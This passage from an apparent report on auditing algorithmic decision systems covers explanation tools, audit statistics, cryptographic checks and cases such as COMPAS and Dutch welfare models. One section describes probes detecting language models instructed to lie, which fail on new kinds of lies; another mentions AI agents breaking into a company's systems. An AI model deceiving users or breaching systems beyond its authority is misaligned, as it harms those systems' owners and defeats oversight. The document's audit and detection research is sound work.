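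Two changes to the procedure seemed to help participants correct the model's mistakes. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights did better than those who had seen them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. The researchers suspect that the weights had distracted people from the apartment.

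These results weaken one argument for readable models, that staff who can see the rule will notice when it goes wrong. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that Rudin's proposal would help auditors, because the participants had to price one apartment after another, while an auditor can study a rule for days and work out in advance which kinds of cases it will handle badly.

### Data scientists and explanation tools

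Knowing machine learning only partly protects people from misreading an explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists who used one of two tools. One was SHAP, applied to a model of boosted decision trees. The other displayed a generalised additive model (GAM), a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input.

The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from census data. The researchers had built in six common problems. For example, they had set the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed. One of the others wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood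 the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience gave similar results. All of them could consult a tutorial, yet only 5.6% accurately described what the scores in an explanation of a single case represented, and 54.6% did not understand the scores at all. One participant concluded from a ranking of inputs by SHAP value that the model did "not seem to be very much impacted by ethnicity or gender bias." Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a low ranking in such a chart can't support that conclusion.

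About half of the survey participants saw charts on which the researchers had switched the labels, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but considered it about as ready for use. Only 18.3% of all participants rated its readiness as low.

People who had used machine learning for longer, or who used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately, and those with more years of experience were also less willing to put the model into use. But experience was only weakly correlated with lower confidence that the model was reasonable (−0.27). For example, a participant with two months' experience worried about the jump in income around age 38, while one with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in charts with switched labels. Kaur and colleagues had not planned these analyses of experience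 in advance, so the results are less certain than their main findings.

People who used the GAM read their charts more accurately and with less mental effort than people who used SHAP, and they doubted the model more when the labels were wrong. These results support the case for readable models for people with some training, although the two groups looked at different models.

None of these experiments tested training by comparing people who had received it with similar people who had not. Everyone in the survey had the same tutorial, and experienced data scientists may differ from beginners in other ways. The best evidence that instruction helps comes from short, specific warnings, such as a list of women's colleges or a note about an odd apartment. A bank auditor may therefore benefit less from a general course on SHAP than from knowing which inputs tend to act as proxies in lending.

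### From lay reviewers to auditors

The results apply most directly to people who review automated decisions one at a time, such as a loan officer who sees a score and a chart for each applicant. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies partly on such people to oversee high-risk systems. A loan officer knows more about lending than a crowd worker does, but also sees the model only through individual cases. In the loan experiment, the model accepted three of five men and two of five women, and nobody could tell from ten applicants whether the difference reflected bias or chance. Reliably distinguishing acceptance rates of 60% and 40% takes about 100 people in each group.

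An auditor with a few hundred decisions could make that comparison without any explanation. The bar exam model that 83 people failed to work out would be even easier to expose. A table of its predictions by race and sex would show a pass rate of zero for Black men and 100% for everyone else. An auditor who could query the model would only need to change the race in one Black man's file to see the prediction switch from fail to pass. For both checks, the auditor has to think of comparing groups but doesn't need to know much about machine learning. A proxy such as the college would take more work to detect, because the auditor would also need data on the applicants' sex.

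Auditors also have a different task. Participants in these experiments tried to predict who would repay a loan or pass an exam, and Goyal and colleagues avoided mentioning fairness at first to see who noticed the bias unprompted. An auditor looks for unfairness from the start and has weeks instead of minutes. The data scientists were closer to auditors in skill, but they judged a model as its developers would, and many seemed inclined to approve it.

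But time and data would not prevent every mistake. The 11 data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues watched had the full dataset and could run their own analyses. One ran a statistical test, found that its result for the effect of age matched SHAP's, and reported, "All's good!" The results matched because both reflected the same altered data. An auditor who checks an explanation only against the model's training data could make the same mistake. To avoid it, the auditor would need to know how the bank collected and prepared its records.

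Auditors could also help the loan officers. The model's acceptance rates for men and women, together with a list of the colleges that acted as proxies, made up for the harmful effect of the charts. A bank could give its staff similar information about its own model, but someone would first have to calculate it from the records of many applicants.

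## Simulated audits: how much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

The simplest fairness audit compares how often a system decides in favour of people from different groups. The auditor doesn't need an explanation of the model, so the main practical question is how many decisions they have to collect.

### Comparing approval rates

Suppose a bank approved 50% of the men and 40% of the women in an auditor's sample. The gap is 10 percentage points, but another sample of the same bank's applicants would give a slightly different figure. With n people in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval (a range calculated so that it contains the true gap in 95% of samples) is

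gap ± 1.96 × √[(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / n]

The auditor needs about 753 men and 753 women to measure the gap between them with a margin of error of ±5 points. Halving the margin to ±2.5 points takes four times as many people, about 3,012 in each group. With only 100 in each group, the margin is ±13.7 points, so the true gap could be zero. The number of inputs the model uses does not affect these figures.

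The smaller group limits the precision. If the sample contains 10,000 men but only 100 women, the margin is still ±9.7 points. The problem is worse for groups that combine several characteristics, such as older women from one ethnic minority. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how large a group must be for a comparison to be useful in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a system refuses half of all applicants, it must refuse at least nine members of a group of ten before the difference is statistically significant. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, a higher refusal rate can be significant only in a group of at least 35, and in a group of exactly 35 the system must refuse every member.

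Ferrara and colleagues recommend testing whether a gap differs from zero, instead of comparing it with a fixed limit that ignores the size of the group. This prevents false alarms about small groups, but in large groups it flags gaps too small to matter. With 100,000 people in each group, a difference of half a percentage point would be statistically significant. An auditor still has to state how large a gap is acceptable, and should report the gap's confidence interval next to that limit.

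*Same Model, Different People* (2026) gives a practical reason to report the interval. It describes fairness audits, with a limit of 5 points, that were rerun on the same models with different numerical settings, such as lower-precision arithmetic. The reruns changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts where the interval contained the limit, and none of the other 43.

All of this takes only introductory statistics. Finding enough suitable cases is harder, especially for an outsider who has to submit queries because the company won't share its records. Patient files and job applications are confidential, public datasets may not resemble the people the system serves, and companies charge for every query to a commercial model. An auditor can save queries by choosing each one based on the answers so far, as *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) does with language models.

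Auditors can also share the work. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals, employers and civil-society organisations each query a model with their own confidential cases and exchange only four counts: the number of people in each of two groups, and the number in each group who got a favourable decision. They should add up the counts instead of averaging their separate results, as this invented example shows.

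| | Minority applicants approved | Majority applicants approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt charity | 45 of 90 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0 points |
| Trade association | 8 of 10 (80%) | 72 of 90 (80%) | 0 points |
| Both together | 53 of 100 (53%) | 77 of 100 (77%) | 24 points |

Neither organisation would find a gap in its own results. The gap appears in the combined results because the bank approves fewer of the charity's clients, most of whom belong to the minority. The bank may or may not be able to justify that, but an auditor who averaged the two results would miss the gap and so would not ask the bank to explain it.

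Biswas and colleagues simulated 20 auditors estimating the bias of a language model that flagged toxic comments. When the auditors' collections of comments differed greatly, their separate estimates became almost worthless. The middle 90% of the estimates spanned 1.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, and many auditors got the direction of the bias wrong.

### The argument for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only submit queries can't conduct a rigorous audit. Since nobody can try every input, queries can reveal a fault but can't prove its absence without further assumptions. The auditor also can't examine parts of a system separately, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs, and can learn little about what caused a fault. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

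White-box access lets an auditor gather evidence from inside the model. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' political views. If a classifier could not predict from the model's internal activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than a hundred balanced answers. An auditor could look for an applicant's race in a hiring model in the same way. Finding it would not prove that the model used it, so the auditor would also need an experiment like that of Karvonen and Marks, who neutralised race inside the model and checked whether the decisions changed.

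Documents and data from outside the model help an auditor decide where to look. If the people who labelled the training data were unrepresentative, their prejudices may have passed into the model. If the company has already tested for sex discrimination, the auditor can spend more time on age or disability.

Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to protect companies' secrets. A company could run the auditor's analyses on its own servers without releasing the model's weights, or let auditors work in a secure room on its premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Auditors could also have legal duties of confidentiality, as financial auditors do.

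Auditors can work on a company's premises and still have limited access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's software agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

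The case for deeper access is strongest for rare failures, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and much of Casper and colleagues' evidence concerns these. A difference in approval rates is spread over many ordinary decisions, so a large enough random sample will reveal it if the answers are genuine. Casper and colleagues review other research and do not measure how much each level of access would improve a fairness audit.

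### Neural networks as stand-ins for auditors

Goyal and colleagues (a different Goyal from the one who ran the loan experiments) did measure this. For each of three audit tasks, they used a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. The probe received information an auditor might have, such as a set of queries and the model's answers. They trained it on examples for which they knew the correct result, then tested it on new ones.

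The simulated audits repeated the probe's training with different amounts of access, data and computing power. Access ranged from the final decision back through the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Data meant the number of queries or, for language models, recorded conversations. Computing power meant the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. Comparing the results shows whether an auditor who lacks one resource can make up for it with another.

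**Estimating a gap.** The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and adjusted the training to produce a wide range of demographic parity gaps. Each classifier had five inputs, including the person's group. The probe estimated the gap using between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group.

For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs are enough to calculate it.

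Larger probes reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, but this doesn't mean that a real auditor needs much computing power, because the probe had to learn a calculation that an auditor can do by subtracting one average from another. The simulated audits were also very small. Even with 100 queries, subtraction at approval rates of 50% and 40% would be wrong by about 8 points on average. A regulator with thousands of lending decisions has little reason to train a probe.

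In the second task, the probe had to detect whether a company had falsified its model's answer to a query by reporting the answer to a different query. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers, again with five inputs, and produced an honest and a falsified answer for each query.

They scored the probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

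When the probe was given only final decisions, its score stayed at about 0.50 however much data or computing power it had. The word "approved" looks the same whichever applicant it is for. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, access to the raw score raised the probe's score by 0.08, the last hidden layer added another 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the first layer helps because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. Extra queries also helped, up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely did.

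These gains bring the average score to about 0.69, so the probe would still rank about three in ten pairs incorrectly. That might justify a closer look at a company, but not an accusation. The average includes probes that had very little data, so a well-equipped auditor could do better. But the auditor would need machine-learning skills, a large collection of similar models to train the probe on, and confidence that the activations were genuine. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking activations consistently across several layers is harder than changing a final decision, but that detecting such a fake would take a sophisticated probe and many samples.

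**Detecting lies by language models.** The third task used four existing language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. The training examples came from conversations in which a user asked whether a statement was true. In some, the model had been instructed to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model followed that instruction and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The table shows the average AUROC for the largest probes. Probes without access to the model's hidden layers received the text of the reply and a summary of the probabilities the model had assigned to its words.

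| Training conversations | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 conversations would therefore do slightly better than one with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. A company that wanted to protect its model could offer access to one layer and disclose little else, though for one of the four models, Mistral, deeper layers continued to provide useful information.

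With full access and all the data, the probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. In one of these, a user stated a harmful purpose and the model deliberately chose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. For two of the language models, the probes scored 0.49 and 0.47 on this kind of lie, no better than guessing. More training data tended to slightly lower scores on new kinds of lies, probably because the probes became too specialised.

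None of the lies concerned a decision about a person, so this type of detector might miss a false reason that a hiring model gives for rejecting a candidate. To test this, an auditor would need examples of false reasons from hiring decisions, and someone would have to establish that they were false.

This audit also needed little computing power. Running the training and test conversations through the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to collect its activations took 1.2 hours of graphics-processor time. Logistic regression performed about as well as the neural probes in almost all cases, so an auditor who knows how to extract activations from a large model could analyse them with familiar tools. Judging whether the detector suits a particular case takes more expertise than building it.

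Goyal and colleagues had an important advantage over a real auditor because they knew the correct answers and could train their probes on them. A real auditor has no collection of 1,155 similar lending models with known gaps. Some of the study's results also describe the best of 64 runs. However, a different method might achieve more with the same resources.

Models with five artificial inputs also poorly represent a credit model with dozens of correlated ones. The order of importance is more believable than the exact numbers because it follows from the tasks. An auditor can see a gap in outcomes from the outputs alone but may not be able to detect a substituted answer that way. The results therefore support Casper and colleagues when the auditor doubts the company's honesty, but much less when the auditor only wants to measure a gap. The simulations did not cover source code, training data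 or documents, which are the most likely to explain why a gap exists.

### Checking that the answers are genuine

An audit by query assumes that the company answers the auditor as it would answer a customer. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption, citing a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had monitored Japanese regulators' searches of its public ad library and removed the scam ads those searches would have found.

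One defence is to include check queries for which the auditor already knows the company's real answer, perhaps from applying as an ordinary customer. A single wrong answer then exposes the company. If it alters m of n answers, and the auditor includes k check queries, Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching it as

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where q is the probability that the company fails to recognise a check query.

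Suppose an auditor submits 400 queries, 200 from each group, and q is 0.8. To make the gap look 10 points smaller, the company has to alter at least 20 answers. With 50 check queries, the auditor has an 87% chance of catching the company. With five, the chance falls to 18%. The chance is also 18% with 50 check queries if the company hides one point of the gap, which requires altering only two answers. Check queries are therefore best at catching the most serious concealment. They require little mathematical skill, but the auditor has to collect the answers discreetly and make the check queries look like the others.

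Godinot and colleagues propose strengthening this defence by hiding from the company which answers the auditor will use. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of cases. The company records its model's answer to every case and commits to those answers cryptographically, so it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves a random selection through private information retrieval, a technique for fetching entries from a database without its owner learning which ones. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit. Retrieving one entry from a database of about a gigabyte took roughly a tenth of a second.

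In their examples, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. For a model trained on the COMPAS data, with 50 check queries and a company that wanted to hide half of a 16-point racial gap, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%. These figures come from the formula above and assume a cautious company that removes its whole gap. A company willing to risk failing the audit would alter fewer answers, and the gain in detection would be smaller. The method is also weaker when group sizes are very unequal. In a dataset of social media posts where the smallest language group made up 8%, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

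Another defence is to compare the company's answers with data from another source, as *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) recommends. For a bank, these could be decision letters that customers donate to a consumer organisation. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that auditors who rely on the company alone cannot detect some manipulation, however many queries they make. The second source doesn't have to be perfect. In an experiment on census income data, the auditor guessed people's sex from their names with 94.2% accuracy. With 127 cross-checks among 750 queries, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time. This work depends less on machine learning than on finding people who will share their data and knowing how their cases differ from the average customer's.

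When several organisations pool their results, one of them may be working for the company. In the simulation by Biswas and colleagues, invented counts from two of 22 participants were enough to make an unfair model look fair. They propose auditing in rounds and giving less weight to any participant whose new counts don't fit its own earlier ones. Comparing participants with each other would work less well, because an honest hospital with unusual patients would look suspicious. With this safeguard, no moderately or very unfair model passed as fair, even when 49% of the participants were dishonest. The simulation assumed that the dishonest participants did not coordinate with each other.

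Cryptography can also let a company prove a result without revealing its model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof as a way for one party to convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For example, a company could prove that its secret model's approval gap on a given set of applicants is below 5 points. *ZK-SR117* (2026) demonstrates such proofs on 32,768 real US mortgage applications from 2022, split into 32 batches. Proving the result for each batch took less than four seconds, and the combined figure was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap.

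With a proof of this kind, auditors don't have to trust the company's arithmetic, but somebody still has to check the assumptions behind it, including that the applicants are representative and that the model in the proof is the one the bank uses. Few auditors could verify the cryptography themselves, so most would have to rely on specialists to design and test the software. They would still need to understand what has been proved.

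A company can change its model even after an honest audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, show that an audit of a limited number of cases binds a company only on those cases. Testing more cases reduces the room for later changes but does not eliminate it. Repeated, unannounced audits would help, and so would a proof with each decision that it came from the audited model. Such proofs are possible in principle, but a bank would have to build them into its everyday lending.

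A regulator with legal powers can demand the bank's records of past decisions and compare a random selection with the letters customers received, which is simpler than submitting new queries. If the bank falsified those records, they would contradict letters the customers already have. The examiner does not need to understand neural networks but must be able to tell whether the records are complete, including whether they cover applications that people abandoned or that staff discouraged before the model scored them.

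## What outside audits of systems in use have found

The auditors in the simulations knew which kind of unfairness to measure and usually had the data to measure it. Auditors of a system in use have to obtain the data first, then decide what counts as unfair treatment. In the best-known cases, these steps were harder than the statistical analysis, and explanations of individual decisions would rarely have made them easier.

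### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial score at one large academic hospital. The team included doctors and an economist. Unusually, it had access to the insurance claims that went into the algorithm, the scores it produced, the quantity the developers had trained it to predict, and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

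The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs, and the hospital treated predicted cost as a measure of need. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest that barriers to reaching care, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors may all contribute to this difference.

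To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict, which no model could know in advance. In a more practical test, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data. When the models predicted flare-ups of chronic illness instead of total cost, the Black share of the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%.

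A correct SHAP chart for one of these patients would have looked sensible. If one of two people with the same illnesses had trouble getting to a clinic and so used $1,800 less care last year, that person's chart would show a lower score because of low spending, few procedures and few prescriptions. A doctor could easily read this as a sign of better health. Race would not appear, because the algorithm did not use it. The mistake was in the choice of what to predict, which attribution methods do not test because they only divide a prediction among its inputs. A chart with past spending at the top might have led a careful reader to ask what the algorithm was predicting, but one sentence of documentation would have answered that directly.

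The simplest outcome test would also have missed the bias. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the threshold, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. An auditor who looked only at this impact ratio would have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients. An accuracy check would have found little wrong either, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the health of patients with the same score. That comparison needs little more than averages, but someone had to know that cost is a poor measure of need and where to find a better one.

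Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected very little. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that would have been expected if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer worked with the researchers to change the target to a mixture of cost and health, which cut the excess to 7,758.

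### COMPAS and the choice of an error rate

ProPublica, an American news organisation, had much less access when it examined the COMPAS risk score. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues used a public records request to get the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later criminal records. They never saw the model. These are their figures for reoffending within two years:

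| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated medium or high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated medium or high risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a raised risk rating. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, cited the last row in response, arguing that the score was fair because a raised rating corresponded to about the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

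Both sides were describing the same data. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 how the figures constrain each other:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of people with a raised rating who reoffend, and t is the share of reoffenders who get a raised rating. The false positive rate is in the second row of the table. If COMPAS had been equally reliable for both groups, with v at 61% and t at 63%, the false positive rate would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white ones, because a larger share of the Black defendants reoffended. An imperfect score can't equalise v, t and the false positive rate across groups that reoffend at different rates.

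An explanation of one defendant's score could not have revealed this disagreement, let alone settled it. Race was not an input to COMPAS, so a truthful explanation would have listed things like age and earlier arrests. To find the disagreement, the journalists needed the later records of thousands of people, and then a court or legislature had to decide which errors matter most. The calculations were simple, but the data was difficult to prepare. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had wrongly kept some reoffenders in its two-year sample, which inflated the overall reoffending rate by about a quarter. Correcting the mistake hardly changed the false positive rates.

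ProPublica's claim about how the score worked has held up less well. It concluded from a regression that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of similar age and criminal history. Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tried to reconstruct part of the model from the same data in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). They found that the score did not appear to depend linearly on age, contrary to the company's description. Once they accounted for this, they saw no clear sign that race mattered except through age and criminal history. Outsiders could measure the score's error rates without the model, but they could only guess at the reasons for them.

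The three researchers also noticed people with long criminal records and surprisingly low scores, and suspected that staff had entered some data wrongly. An individual explanation would help here, because a defendant who can see the inputs can point out errors.

### Welfare models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam began using a model in 2017 to rank people on welfare by their risk of fraud. According to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, the city paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results. The city later told Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch investigative newsroom, that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

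The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) recounts how Rotterdam handed over its model file after a year of negotiations and accidentally released the training data in the source code of some charts. With these files, journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED could reconstruct the model and see how it scored people. Being a woman, a parent, young or less than fluent in Dutch affected a person's score. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that the model used information about clothing and targeted single mothers from migrant backgrounds.

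Individual explanations could have helped in this case because several of the troubling traits were inputs to the model. A truthful list of what had raised a woman's score might have included her sex or her Dutch language skills. But people who don't know that a model has flagged them have no reason to ask for an explanation, and the journalists still needed the model and the data to measure how the traits affected scores in general.

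Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was an explainable boosting machine, a type of GAM and therefore readable. It used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out sex, nationality, age and postal code. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by journalists from three newsrooms, reports that the city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

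The city defined fairness as an equal risk of wrongful investigation for different groups. In May 2022 its analysts found that the first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality, even though nationality was not an input. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The analysts gave some past cases in the training data more weight and others less, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared.

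The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the pilot ran from April to July 2023, with enforcement staff checking the model's results. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. The model was also no better than caseworkers at picking out the applications that deserved a closer look. In November 2023 the city ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

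The journalists obtained several versions of the model and data on real applicants through a public records request. They reproduced the bias in the first version and found another bias, against applicants with children, that the city had not looked for.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. With so few applications, part of the change may be due to chance. Another possible reason is that the city trained the model on 3,400 people whom investigators had already picked out, and ordinary applicants may differ from them.

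To find the bias, the city's analysts needed the results of the investigations and each applicant's nationality and sex, which the model did not contain. They knew exactly how each input affected the score, but each input looked defensible on its own, so reading the model could not have revealed the bias. An accurate explanation of one applicant's score would not have revealed it either.

The outside reviews did not prevent the failure either, but the city's own monitoring caught it before the model replaced any caseworkers. The city had also measured the caseworkers' decisions and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It went back to relying on those decisions when it dropped the model. An audit that examines only the software can't show whether removing it would make decisions fairer.

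The Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, was the only body that refused to support the experiment. It persuaded the city to remove age and some other inputs, then called for an end to the experiment. Its main argument was that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council didn't need technical skill to make that argument, and the city could not have answered it with a bias test.

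### A public auditor with a right of access

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines the central government's spending and management. It has a legal right to information from ministries, so it does not depend on leaks or goodwill, and it has its own technical staff. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it checked each system against a published framework covering governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics. Three of the nine systems met all the basic requirements. The other six included a police system that forecasts where and when crimes are likely, which the police had not checked for bias.

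This audit mostly examined how agencies controlled their systems. A missing bias check is a serious failing, but it doesn't show that the system is biased, and an agency can have every procedure in place and still get a biased result, as Amsterdam did. Such audits are useful because a public body can repeat them across many agencies and find faults that no explanation of a decision would reveal, such as a ministry that has left control of its algorithm to a supplier.

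### Reading the source code of X

Auditors very rarely get to read the source code of a system in use. A 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one in which they did. The social media platform X has published much of the code that selects and ranks posts, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, tested how much an outsider could learn from it. Ranking posts is less serious than refusing a loan, but an auditor would meet the same obstacles at a bank that offered its code.

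The release contains about 615,000 lines. The researchers started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it. They also checked whether the current system could reach each piece of code. X had left old code in the release, including 36 references to settings that no longer exist there, and a less careful auditor would have mistaken these for secrets.

An outside audit of X's released code found 13 places where the running code depends on something X did not publish. For example, the code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the reader doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, so a reply from a stranger keeps 0.5625 of its original score. But X can override both multipliers in production. The original score comes from an unpublished model that predicts how the reader will respond, and the release sets all 30 weights for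 combining such predictions to zero.

Bekavac and Mayer could not determine from X's code whether paying for a blue checkmark gets a user's posts shown more widely. Code from 2023 multiplied the scores of paying authors' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. In the 2025 version, these multipliers are gone or can no longer run, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status. The code doesn't show how much difference that status makes, or what leads Grok, X's language model, to label a post "spam" or "low quality".

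An auditor could answer the question about the checkmark better with a few thousand queries to the ranking model than with the source code. The auditor could submit the same post with and without the checkmark and compare the scores. Bekavac and Mayer list this kind of comparison among the evidence a researcher should request under the EU's Digital Services Act. An explanation of why one post appeared in one person's timeline would settle the question only if it disclosed the checkmark's effect and somebody could verify it.

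X's released code helps an auditor decide what to ask. Without it, few people would have guessed that the system has a label for each post's political leaning, with an option to log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each user sees. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for measurement, and nothing in the release contradicts that.

Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and follow references through the code, then verified every claim themselves. Such tools make a large codebase less work to read, but someone still has to recognise that a piece of code is dead or that a default value means little. Bekavac and Mayer did not test whether a less experienced auditor could do that with the same help.

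### Explaining Amazon's ranking from recorded results

An explanation method helped in an audit of Amazon's search results, where the auditors produced the explanations themselves. For The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its "Brands" in Search Results* (2021), journalists collected the first page of results for 3,492 popular searches. Amazon's own brands and exclusive products made up 5.8% of the listings but held 19.5% of the top spots. Amazon denied favouring its brands and called many of these listings "merchandising placements" rather than search results.

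The Markup compared the first and second unsponsored results in 1,415 Amazon searches to find out what distinguished the top product. It trained a random forest on ratings, reviews and other visible information to predict which of the two Amazon had put first. It then retrained the model with one piece of information removed at a time and found that being an Amazon brand mattered most to its predictions.

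Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these pairs in *Rule of Thumb*. They trained several models that imitated Amazon's choices with similar accuracy (69% to 72%) and used SHAP to explain each one. SHAP ranked the Amazon brand first for every model, but the order of the other inputs differed between models. Amazon could have dismissed any finding about those other inputs by attributing it to the auditors' choice of model.

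Their own method needs only recorded inputs and results. It fits one formula to all the records:

predicted result = F(G + the sum of the contributions of the known inputs)

G is a starting value, and F turns the total into a probability. During training the program hides inputs at random, so each contribution has to be useful even when other information is missing. Rule of Thumb therefore measures how well an input predicts the decision, whereas SHAP and LIME measure how a model's output changes when somebody changes the input. On the Amazon data, Rule of Thumb also put the brand first, but gave considerable weight to whether Amazon was the seller. Rawal and colleagues present this as a new insight and a possible sign that Amazon favours other companies' products when it sells them itself.

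The Markup's original figures already contained a trace of this result:

| Information about the two products | Accuracy when used alone | Accuracy lost when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon brand or exclusive | 70.7% | 9.7 points |
| Sold by Amazon | 61.5% | 0.8 points |
| Random number | 49.3% | 0.9 points |

Knowing the seller helps the model a good deal when it has no other information, but adds no more than a random number once it has the rest. This is probably because Amazon itself sells nearly all the products of its own brands, so the seller partly indicates the brand. Because Rule of Thumb often hides the brand during training, it counts this overlap toward the seller's importance.

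The Markup's counts also give little support to the suspicion about other companies' products. Competing brands that independent merchants both sold and shipped had 5.8% of the listings and 4.2% of the top spots. By subtraction, competing brands that Amazon sold or shipped had 71.1% of the listings but only 16.6% of the top spots. The counts don't account for ratings or sales, so they don't rule out favouritism, but the new finding is only a lead to investigate.

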